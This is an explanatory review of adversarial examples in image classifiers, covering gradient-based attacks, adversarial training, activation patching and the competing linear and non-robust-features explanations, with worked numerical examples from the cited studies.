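# Adversarial vulnerability as the sum of many small input changes, and whether any component is to blame

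## Adversarial examples, perturbation size and what counts as a component

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong, although a person would still give it the original label. Most of the research concerns photographs. An attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier (a program trained on labelled pictures to name what a new one shows) names the wrong object, often with high confidence. Researchers have known of the effect in deep neural networks since 2013 but still disagree about its cause. Some trace it to particular parts of the network, while others hold that no part is broken and that the error is the sum of many small contributions.

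Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make AlexNet, a classifier for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), give a wrong label of their choice. In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, though the changes were hard to see by eye. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

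Random noise harms accuracy far less than adversarial changes do, because the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and the model still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that spread reduced accuracy to zero.

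### Measuring the change

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Researchers measure the size of an attacker's changes to these numbers with a norm, a rule that converts all the changes into a single number.

Suppose a picture has three grey pixels with values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.70, and an attacker changes them by +0.02, −0.01 and +0.02. The max norm of this perturbation is the largest change to any pixel, ignoring sign, which is 0.02. The 2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0004) = 0.03. If the attacker changed only the first pixel, the max norm would still be 0.02, but the 2-norm would fall to 0.02.

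The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A max-norm budget lets the attacker change every value by the full ε at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by 4/255 gives a total change with a 2-norm of about 6.1, although each value moves by only about 0.016.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the max norm by the precision of digital images. A file with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should ignore such differences too. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found this reasonable but arbitrary. Changing one corner pixel by ε and changing every pixel by ε give the same max norm, but a human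 viewer would hardly call the two changes equal. They preferred the 2-norm, while granting that the choice matters little in practice except for its effect on the direction of the perturbation.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

The standard attacks find that direction from the input gradient, which is the list of rates at which the model's loss changes as each input value changes. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. An attacker keeps the model fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training uses a gradient to change the model's internal numbers and lower the loss on fixed images.

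The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the input gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the gradient for the three-pixel picture is (3, −1, 0.5). With ε = 0.02, FGSM moves the pixels by +0.02, −0.02 and +0.02. The third pixel moves as far as the first, even though it has a sixth of the influence, because a max-norm budget lets each pixel move by up to ε regardless of how far the others move. Under a 2-norm budget, the best small step follows the gradient, so the first pixel would move most. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude step as evidence that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs.

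Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original to the nearest value within the budget. The attack usually starts at a random point inside the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), for example, used ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Ten steps in the same direction would total 20/255, so without the projection the perturbation could exceed the budget.

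In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that this did not prove that no worse input exists within the budget.

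### Transfer and adversarial training

Both attacks require access to the model's internals, but an attacker without it can often build the adversarial example on a substitute model. An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model it was not made for. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by training several small classifiers on MNIST and trying each one's adversarial examples on the others. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons caused a similar network with layers of 100 neurons to err on 20.3% of the images, while larger random noise caused it no errors. The rate was only 6.6% in the opposite direction, so transfer is uneven. Examples also transferred between networks trained on entirely different images, so the effect is hard to attribute to the accidents of a single training run.

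Adversarial training attacks a model's inputs during training so that the model learns to resist such attacks. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as two nested searches. The inner search finds the change δ within the budget that most raises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), and the outer search finds the parameters θ that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used FGSM for the inner search, and on MNIST they cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the model of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under direct PGD attack and 64% under transfer attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

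Nine years of work since then have raised these figures without closing the gap. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench, a public ranking based on a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. The top ImageNet model there classifies 78.80% of ordinary images correctly and 62.12% under a max-norm attack of 4/255. For CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the best figures are 93.6% and 75.28%. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so these figures are the best listed results rather than an upper limit. Still, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used four of the strongest robust ImageNet classifiers in November 2026, and the classifiers' accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

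Part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues showed attacked images to people and estimated human accuracy at about 90%. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, so the image was not an adversarial example in the strict sense. Their best model scored 74%, and bad labels cannot explain the difference of about 16 percentage points between the model and people.

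### Components and how to test them

A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can alter separately. The smallest is a weight, a single learned number. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a neuron as a function of the form σ(w·x + b), which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function σ to the total. Neurons form layers, and in the simplest design each layer reads only the one before it. Convolutional networks scan an image with small learned filters, and the outputs of one filter across the image make up a channel. Transformers, the other main design, contain attention heads, which carry information from one part of the input to another.

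Ablation means replacing a component's output with a neutral value, such as zero or the component's average output over a dataset, to see what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average because zero is an arbitrary output. Either replacement can put the network into a state that no real input produces. Accuracy may therefore drop after ablation because the network has lost what the component computes, or because the replacement has put it in an abnormal state.

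In activation patching, which is more targeted, the experimenter copies a component's output from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs: one on a clean input, with the internal outputs saved; one on a corrupted input; and a patched run on the corrupted input, in which the experimenter replaces one component's output with its saved clean output. The paper's examples are pairs of sentences, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A photograph and its adversarial version make a similar pair, since they differ only in the perturbation.

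The result needs a scale. Let M be some measure of the model's answer, for instance its score for the right label minus its score for the wrong one. Then

normalised patch effect = (M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted))

A value of 0 means the patch recovered none of the clean result, and 1 means it recovered all of it. Suppose that "dog" scores 6 points above "ostrich" on the clean photograph, 4 points below it on the adversarial one and 1 point above it after the patch. The effect is (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5. The value can fall below 0 if a patch makes the adversarial result worse, or rise above 1 if it overshoots the clean result.

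In a network where each layer takes input only from the one before it, copying in the clean output of a whole layer always gives an effect of 1, because everything after that layer then runs exactly as it would on the clean image. A high value is therefore not evidence that the layer is to blame, since it may only have passed on a change that began earlier.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean outputs into the corrupted run shows which parts are sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying corrupted outputs into the clean run shows which parts are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components. If the right answer needs both, restoring only one achieves nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. If one of the two is enough, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one doesn't break it.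 Some networks also contain backup components that compensate when others fail. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so a simple ablation would have made the original component look much less important than it was.

### Two senses of "feature"

The word "feature" causes confusion in this literature because it has two senses that bear on the dispute. One is a data feature, which is a function of the input that may correlate with the label. For example, if most frogs in a dataset sit on leaves, the share of green in a photograph is a data feature that predicts "frog". A data feature is a property of the images, whether or not any network uses it.

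An internal feature is a direction in a network's activations (the outputs of its neurons) that stands for some property of the input. A "direction" here is a weighted combination of neurons, which may be one neuron or hundreds. Szegedy and colleagues also contributed to this usage. They compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that most strongly activated random combinations of neurons, and found recognisable shared properties to about the same degree in both. They concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole more than in individual units. An internal feature can track a data feature, as when some direction responds to green, but a claim about one may not hold for the other. Goodfellow and colleagues use "feature" in another sense, to mean a single input value.

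### The search for a faulty part

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often hope to trace an error to a particular component, as a programmer traces a bug to a line of code. Zhang and Nanda list fixing model errors among the benefits of understanding a model's internal mechanisms. Some explanations of adversarial failure imply that the search for such a component will fail. If a thousand components contributed equally to the error and their contributions simply added up, restoring any one of them would give a patch effect of 0.001, and none would stand out. Researchers disagree about whether real adversarial errors are spread out this way or come mostly from a few neurons, channels or layers.

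In the earliest explanation, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples come from rare irregularities in what the network has learned, which form low-probability "pockets" in the space of possible images. Random sampling almost never hits a pocket, yet one lies close to nearly every ordinary picture. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, and Tanay and Griffin turned this analogy into a toy classifier meant to separate positive from negative numbers. It answers correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. A number drawn at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier passes any random test, even though every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

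The analogy shows that high accuracy and nearby errors can coexist but, as Tanay and Griffin point out, it doesn't explain why training should produce such an odd rule. The usual explanation was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, so their outputs can change sharply between neighbouring points. That is hard to reconcile with transfer, because if the pockets were accidents of one network's erratic behaviour, a second network trained on different images should have its pockets elsewhere. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued for nearly the opposite explanation, that the networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

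## The linear account: many tiny aligned changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear classifier, a model with no hidden layers. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. The total changes at the same rate everywhere, so the classifier can't behave oddly only in isolated regions, yet it still has adversarial examples. In earlier measurements by Szegedy and colleagues, depth made almost no difference to how much the pixels had to change to bring accuracy on MNIST down to zero. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change was 0.062 for a linear classifier, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers each.

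### The dot-product argument

In symbols, the score of a linear classifier is w·x. (Most models also add a bias, which an attacker cannot change.) If the attacker adds a perturbation η to the input, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The attacker wants w·η to be as large as possible without moving any value by more than ε. The best choice, as in FGSM, is to move every value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, so η = ε · sign(w). Each input then adds ε times the size of its weight, and no contribution cancels another:

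w·η = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the mean absolute weight. The budget ε does not depend on n, but the total shift grows in proportion to n as long as m stays the same. To lower a score instead of raising it, the attacker reverses the sign of every change.

Suppose an image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values and every weight in a linear classifier has size 0.001, some positive and some negative. The classifier outputs "yes" for any score above 0, and the clean image scores −1. Changing one value by ε = 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 0.007 × 0.001 = 0.000007 to the score, less than 0.001% of the distance to the threshold. Changing all the values this way adds 150,528 × 0.000007 ≈ 1.054, which raises the score to about 0.054 and changes the output to "yes".

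Changing any 142,858 of the values would be enough to cross the threshold, so nearly 7,700 could stay as they were. Since it doesn't matter which ones change, it is hard to blame any particular value. The smallest budget that works is the distance to the threshold divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 1/150.528 or about 0.0066. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves this formula for any linear classifier. The example holds the clean score at −1, but Tanay and Griffin object that clean scores also grow with the number of inputs.

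Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. A linear model responds to any signal that lines up with its weights, even when the other signals in the picture are far stronger.

### Why random noise does so little

Now suppose someone changes the same image by the same amount per value but picks each sign with a coin toss. Each value still shifts the score by 0.000007, but about half push it up and half push it down. The sum of n random pushes is typically √n times the size of one push, because the squares add up while the cross terms cancel on average. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so the typical shift is 388 × 0.000007 ≈ 0.0027. The aligned change moved the score 388 times as far. For random signs to typically move the score by 1, each value would have to change by about 2.6, which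 is more than the full range of 1 from black to white.

The same square root appears in more general results. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier tolerates random noise about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change, where d is the number of inputs and size is measured in the 2-norm. Franceschi and colleagues showed that for the max norm, this ratio is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If all the weights are equal in size, as in the example, the ratio is exactly √d. If the classifier uses only one pixel, the ratio is of order 1, and random noise is about as dangerous as an attack. A large max-norm ratio is therefore a sign that many inputs each have a small effect.

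Deep networks show the gap too. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the square-root rule to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary (the surface where the predicted class changes) is nearly flat close to the image. To test the rule, they restricted the attacker to m randomly chosen directions out of d and measured the smallest change that altered the label. Under the rule, this change should be √(d/m) times the smallest unrestricted one. Across four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measured ratio averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times as large as the worst case, so a perturbation can be mostly random and still change the label if a small part of it aligns with the worst-case direction.

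Franceschi and colleagues also tested their formula on random noise, using 200 ImageNet photographs and the network VGG-19, and it again predicted fairly accurately how much noise the network would tolerate. The formula also explained why VGG-19 usually gives the same answer when a photograph is stored with only three bits of colour depth, which makes it visibly coarse. The rounding errors are large, but they aren't aligned with the input changes that would alter the network's answer.

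These experiments support half of the linear account by showing that the boundary near ordinary images is close to flat, at least in most directions. They don't show that the score changes steadily on the way to the boundary, which Goodfellow and colleagues needed for a one-step attack on a deep network.

### From linear models to deep networks

They expected this because of how engineers build networks. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. Both are exactly linear except where they switch from one piece to another. The LSTM, a design for sequences such as speech and text, carries its memory forward largely by addition. Even the older sigmoid unit, whose response follows an S-shaped curve, works best in the steep, nearly straight middle of the curve, so engineers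 try to keep it there. Engineers favour all these designs because training follows gradients, which are most useful when responses are close to linear.

If a network behaves this way, the attacker can treat it as a linear model for the length of a small step:

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η · ∇ₓL

Replacing the weights with the input gradient ∇ₓL in the same reasoning gives FGSM, which should raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For a two-class linear model, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other change within the budget raises the loss more. For a deep network, the rise in loss is a prediction that could have turned out to be wrong.

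The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that it labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after one step with ε = 0.007. The network classified the perturbation pattern alone as a nematode (a kind of worm) with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern led to the "gibbon" label only when added to the photograph. Goodfellow adds in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an undated article for a general audience, that the change was too small to survive in the 8-bit image file used for publication and existed only in the more precise numbers that the network received.

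### The 2014 experiments

One photograph is weak evidence, and Goodfellow and colleagues took most of their measurements on MNIST with ε = 0.25, a change that viewers can easily see. They justified this size by noting that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. An MNIST image also has only 784 values, so on the linear account each value has to change more than in a larger image to produce the same total effect.

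The cleanest test of the linear account used a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, trained to tell 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of clean digits wrong and 99% of the attacked ones. Because the classifier is linear, the account applies to it without approximation. The attack makes the same change to every 3 and the opposite change to every 7. This reduces every digit's margin, which is how far its score is on the correct side of the decision threshold, by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Almost every digit had a margin smaller than that. A human observer would see no recognisable connection between the pattern of changes and 3s or 7s.

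The other models classified all ten digits. The results below are for one-step attacks with ε = 0.25. Confidence, listed where the paper reports it, is the average confidence of the wrong answers.

| Model on MNIST | Error under attack | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear, ten classes) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout, trained with ±ε noise on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
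| Maxout, trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Twelve maxout networks averaged | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | 97.5% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The maxout network is deep and nonlinear, yet a single gradient step made it misclassify nearly nine in ten digits. A convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 did no better, with an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. These results suggest that the loss is close to linear over short distances, because a straight step based on the starting slope would usually fail if the slope changed quickly.

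Training on noisy digits hardly helped because the random signs of the noise tend to cancel. Noise with a mean of zero has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so a noisy digit is typically no harder to classify than a clean one, and sometimes easier. Training on noise therefore includes almost no changes that combine to raise the network's error. Adversarial training selects those rare changes and, as reported earlier, reduced the error to 17.9%.

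Another possible explanation is that each network has its own quirks, which would cancel out if several networks were averaged. An experiment tested this by averaging twelve networks that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data and the random choices made during training. Attacking all twelve together produced an error rate of 91.1%. Attacking only one still made the whole group wrong 87.9% of the time, so the weakness was almost entirely shared. Twelve unrelated models would have made a stronger test, because these had the same design and training set.

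Goodfellow and colleagues used a generative model to test whether learning what real digits look like, rather than only how to tell them apart, protects against attack. The model misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of adversarial ones. They concluded that being generative isn't enough by itself, but left open whether another form of generative training might help.

### Models that are not linear

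If the linear account is right, a model that is far from linear should behave differently under attack, and radial basis function (RBF) networks provided a test of this. An RBF unit responds only when the input is close to a stored template, so confidence fades as the input moves away from the template in any direction. A linear unit instead responds more strongly the further the input moves along its weights.

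The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Comparing it with the other models is not entirely fair to them, because a shallow RBF network is a poor classifier that cannot handle much variation in its inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper and more capable versions, every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack also had high error on its training data. They saw a trade-off between how easy a model is to train and how well it resists perturbation.

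In a second experiment, each model classified 10,000 images of pure random noise instead of digits. Giving any digit a probability above one half counted as an error. The deep maxout network erred on 98.35% of the images, with 92.8% average confidence, while the RBF network never erred. This fits the idea that near-linear models become overconfident far from their training data. But the purely linear softmax model erred on only 59.8% of the images, so linearity can't be the only thing that determines the error rate.

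If the damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, training could limit it by penalising that sum, a standard technique called L1 weight decay. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this penalty overestimates what an attacker can do to a deep network. With a penalty coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε that worked well in adversarial training, the maxout network got stuck above 5% error on its training data, and smaller penalties brought no benefit. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that penalising squared weights also reduced accuracy. Their heaviest penalty raised the distortion needed to defeat a linear classifier from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the test error on clean digits from 7.4% to 20%.

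A network with a hidden layer and enough units can be flat around each training image and still give different images different answers, which a linear model can't do. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore thought it misguided to criticise deep networks in particular, since they can at least represent a function that resists attack, although ordinary training doesn't steer them towards one. In their experiments, adversarial training also slightly reduced test error on clean digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.782% with a larger network. Confidence in the remaining wrong answers under attack was still high, averaging 81.4%.

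### How straight the response really is

The most direct evidence for linearity came from plotting a network's logits, the raw scores for the ten digits before the network converts them to probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues added varying amounts of the attack direction to an image of a handwritten 4, and the resulting curves were visibly made of long straight pieces. Once the image crossed into a wrong class, it stayed misclassified over a wide range, and the scores grew extreme as the image moved further out. Goodfellow's later article has a similar plot for a photograph of a car, from minus ten to plus ten times the perturbation.

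Such plots cover one image each and extend far beyond any small budget. A curve can look straight at that scale and still have many bends close to the image. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) examined the short line between a test image and its FGSM version, for networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, and their algorithm finds every point where a line between two images crosses from one region to the next. The line to the FGSM image crossed many regions, whereas it should have stayed within one if the linear account held strictly. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the attack direction had a median of 1.36 times as many crossings as a random direction of the same length.

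Crossings alone would not contradict the linear account if the slope stayed about the same on both sides, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way. They differed by more than 250% on average, and Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the linear account's basic assumption is false. They also found that adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer crossings, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

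This is strong evidence against the account in its literal form. The additive part still holds, because the change in a score along any straight path is a sum with one term per pixel, where each term is the distance the pixel moved times the score's average slope for that pixel along the path. But the terms are no longer guaranteed to all have the right sign. Some pixels may push the score the wrong way by the end of the step, and the attack succeeds if enough of the others push it the right way. FGSM's high success rates in 2014 show that this was often the case.

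The history of attacks also suggests that a network's loss is not exactly linear within the perturbation budget. If it were, one step would already be the best possible attack, and PGD's many small steps would gain nothing. Yet multi-step attacks still fooled models trained to resist one-step attacks. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) say in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that theory has yet to explain this.

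Their own theorem is nonetheless the best mathematical support for the linear account. It concerns networks with one hidden layer and random weights, before any training. For an input of length √d, the network's output and the length of its gradient are both typically about 1. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, so a step of roughly constant length along or against it is enough to change the sign of the output. That step is only about 1/√d of the input's length. For ReLU networks, a single direction that doesn't depend on the input would work nearly as well.

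Later proofs cover more realistic designs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the one-step result to fully connected networks with several layers. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove it for convolutional networks with a fixed number of layers, but their proof requires smooth units, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. None of these theorems covers a trained network, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found their bends in trained ones. The theorems do show that a network can be fragile without having learned anything wrong, because one small step changes a random network's answer even though training has not produced any faulty part in it.

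### Why the same example fools different models

The pockets explanation had more trouble with transfer than with any other fact, but Goodfellow and colleagues thought the linear account explained it well. If the direction of a perturbation matters rather than the exact point it reaches, a perturbation made for one model can also fool a second, as long as it is large enough and has a positive dot product with the second model's gradient.

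Suppose a second classifier, like the one in the worked example, has 150,528 weights of size 0.001 and gives the image a score of −1, but its weights agree in sign with the first classifier's on only three quarters of the inputs. The perturbation made for the first classifier raises the second's score on those inputs and lowers it on the rest, so half of the effect cancels and the score rises by about 0.527, too little to bring it above zero. Doubling ε to 0.014 restores the full increase of 1.054, and the second classifier then misclassifies the image too.

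Szegedy and colleagues had already seen a similar effect when they took adversarial examples made for one small MNIST network and tested them on another with different layer sizes, trained on the same half of the data. At the original distortion of about 0.06, the second network got 26.2% wrong. When they scaled the same perturbations up to 0.1, it got 98% wrong. On a network trained on the other half of the data, the error rate rose from 5.9% to 43%. Random noise of size 0.1 caused error rates below 3% on all three networks. Going further in the same direction made transfer much more likely, whereas it could easily have overshot an isolated pocket of adversarial examples.

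A second model fails when the input change also points roughly in a direction that increases that model's error, but this doesn't explain why it so often gives the same wrong answer as the first. To explain that, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks all come to resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same training data. Different samples of the data lead to roughly the same linear weights, since otherwise learning would not generalise, and similar weights lead to similar mistakes.

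They tested this by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and giving them to a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. On the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of that gap is due to the RBF network making fewer mistakes. When the softmax classifier also made a mistake, it chose the maxout network's digit 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the RBF network was 54.3%.

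The linear model shares more of the deep network's errors than the nonlinear one does, as the hypothesis predicts. But the RBF network, chosen because it isn't linear, still agrees with the deep network 54.3% of the time, while guesses spread evenly over the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the RBF network's behaviour has a strong linear component, noting that it also matched the softmax classifier on 53.6% of their shared errors. Another possible explanation is that mistakes cluster in a few classes. In the noise experiment, 45.3% of the maxout network's false alarms were 5s and none were 8s. If errors under attack are similarly lopsided, two models could agree fairly often without having similar weights.

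Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis didn't explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all of those that carried over to other models. They claimed only that a significant proportion were consistent with linear behaviour being a major cause. Such different models could also agree because they all learn to rely on the same fragile patterns in the images.

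## The non-robust features account: the model uses real but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that shared fragile patterns are a main cause of adversarial examples. Training rewards a classifier only for predicting labels correctly, so it learns to use any pattern that helps, whether or not people can see it. If a faint texture predicts "frog", the classifier will use it alongside the eyes and legs. An attacker can then change the texture without visibly changing the picture. The classifier responds to the altered texture as it would to a natural one, and this same response helps make it accurate on ordinary photographs.

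The linear account explains how tiny changes add up, but not why a trained network would give weight to patterns that look like noise to people. Ilyas and colleagues argue that those patterns do predict the label.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions apply to data features, which turn an input x into a number f(x). Suppose the label y is +1 for photographs of frogs and −1 for everything else, and f(x) is the share of green in the photograph. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, so that features in different units are comparable. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

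E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E means the average over the data. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature points to the correct label and negative when it points to the wrong one. If photographs with more green than average tend to show frogs, the average is positive.

A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if it passes a harder test:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here the attacker first changes each input, within the budget, to make the feature as misleading as possible. A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above 0 on ordinary inputs but fails the harder test even with γ = 0, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average. A feature that is robust under a very small budget may be non-robust under a larger one.

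In this framework, the classifier is linear, but its inputs are features instead of pixels, with a weight w_f for each feature f. For a deep network, the features are the outputs of the penultimate layer, the last one before the final scores. The simplest loss is minus the average of y times the classifier's score. When the two classes are equally common, the bias drops out and the loss becomes

loss = −Σ w_f · ρ_f

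where ρ_f is the usefulness of feature f. Nothing in this sum depends on what an attacker could do. Two features with a usefulness of 0.3 lower the loss by the same amount, even if one would survive every small perturbation and the other would reverse. Ordinary training therefore has no means of telling them apart.

Adversarial training can distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, because a non-robust feature points to the wrong label on average once the inputs are attacked. Giving it positive weight therefore tends to raise the loss. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions don't exactly match the intuitive idea of a fragile pattern, but the definitions do predict how their experiments should turn out.

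### Ten thousand weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already described an artificial task in which each fragile feature is almost useless by itself. Every example has a label y of +1 or −1. The first input value equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest. Each of the other inputs, which are the fragile features, comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

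Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak inputs and η is 0.03. Each one has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03 times y but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. The square-root rule that makes random noise nearly harmless to a linear classifier also makes this classifier accurate, because the random parts of the inputs largely cancel while the small signals add up.

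An attacker with a max-norm budget of 0.06 can shift every weak input by 0.06 against the label. This moves each input's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the average of the inputs has the right sign only about 0.1% of the time. Each input alone has hardly changed and still agrees with the label about 49% of the time. The attack turns every weak input from real evidence for the correct label into equally strong evidence for the wrong one.

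The definitions of usefulness give the following values for this example:

| Data feature | Usefulness on clean data | Usefulness under attack, ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak input | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of all weak inputs, rescaled | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The average is the most useful feature on clean data, so ordinary training favours it over the first input, which is nearly as useful and hardly affected by the attack.

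Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this problem in their task. Under an attack of at least 2η, a classifier's accuracy can't exceed 19 times its error rate on clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore gets at most 19% right under attack, and one with 96% gets at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from examples that the attack makes impossible to tell apart. When the attack shifts the weak inputs of an example with y = +1 and a correct first input against the label, the example looks exactly like a clean one with y = −1 and a wrong first input. To classify that clean example correctly, a classifier has to rely on the weak inputs over the first one, and it will then get the attacked example wrong. The first input is wrong in 5% of clean examples and correct in the other 95%, which is 19 times as many.

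More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself. A classifier that uses only the first input scores 95% with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the d weak inputs are slightly stronger, with η of at least 4/√d, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives over 99% accuracy on clean inputs and under 1% under attack. For any attack budget below 1, adversarial training leads the same classifier to rely on the first input and score 95% on both clean and attacked inputs.

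They found similar behaviour in a linear classifier that separated handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that correlated only weakly with the label, whereas adversarial training gave them none. When they used ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels, the classifier was robust without adversarial training. Adding weaker pixels made it more accurate but less robust. Some of the weak correlations may have been accidents of a finite training set, so this experiment doesn't establish that all the fragile pixels carried real information.

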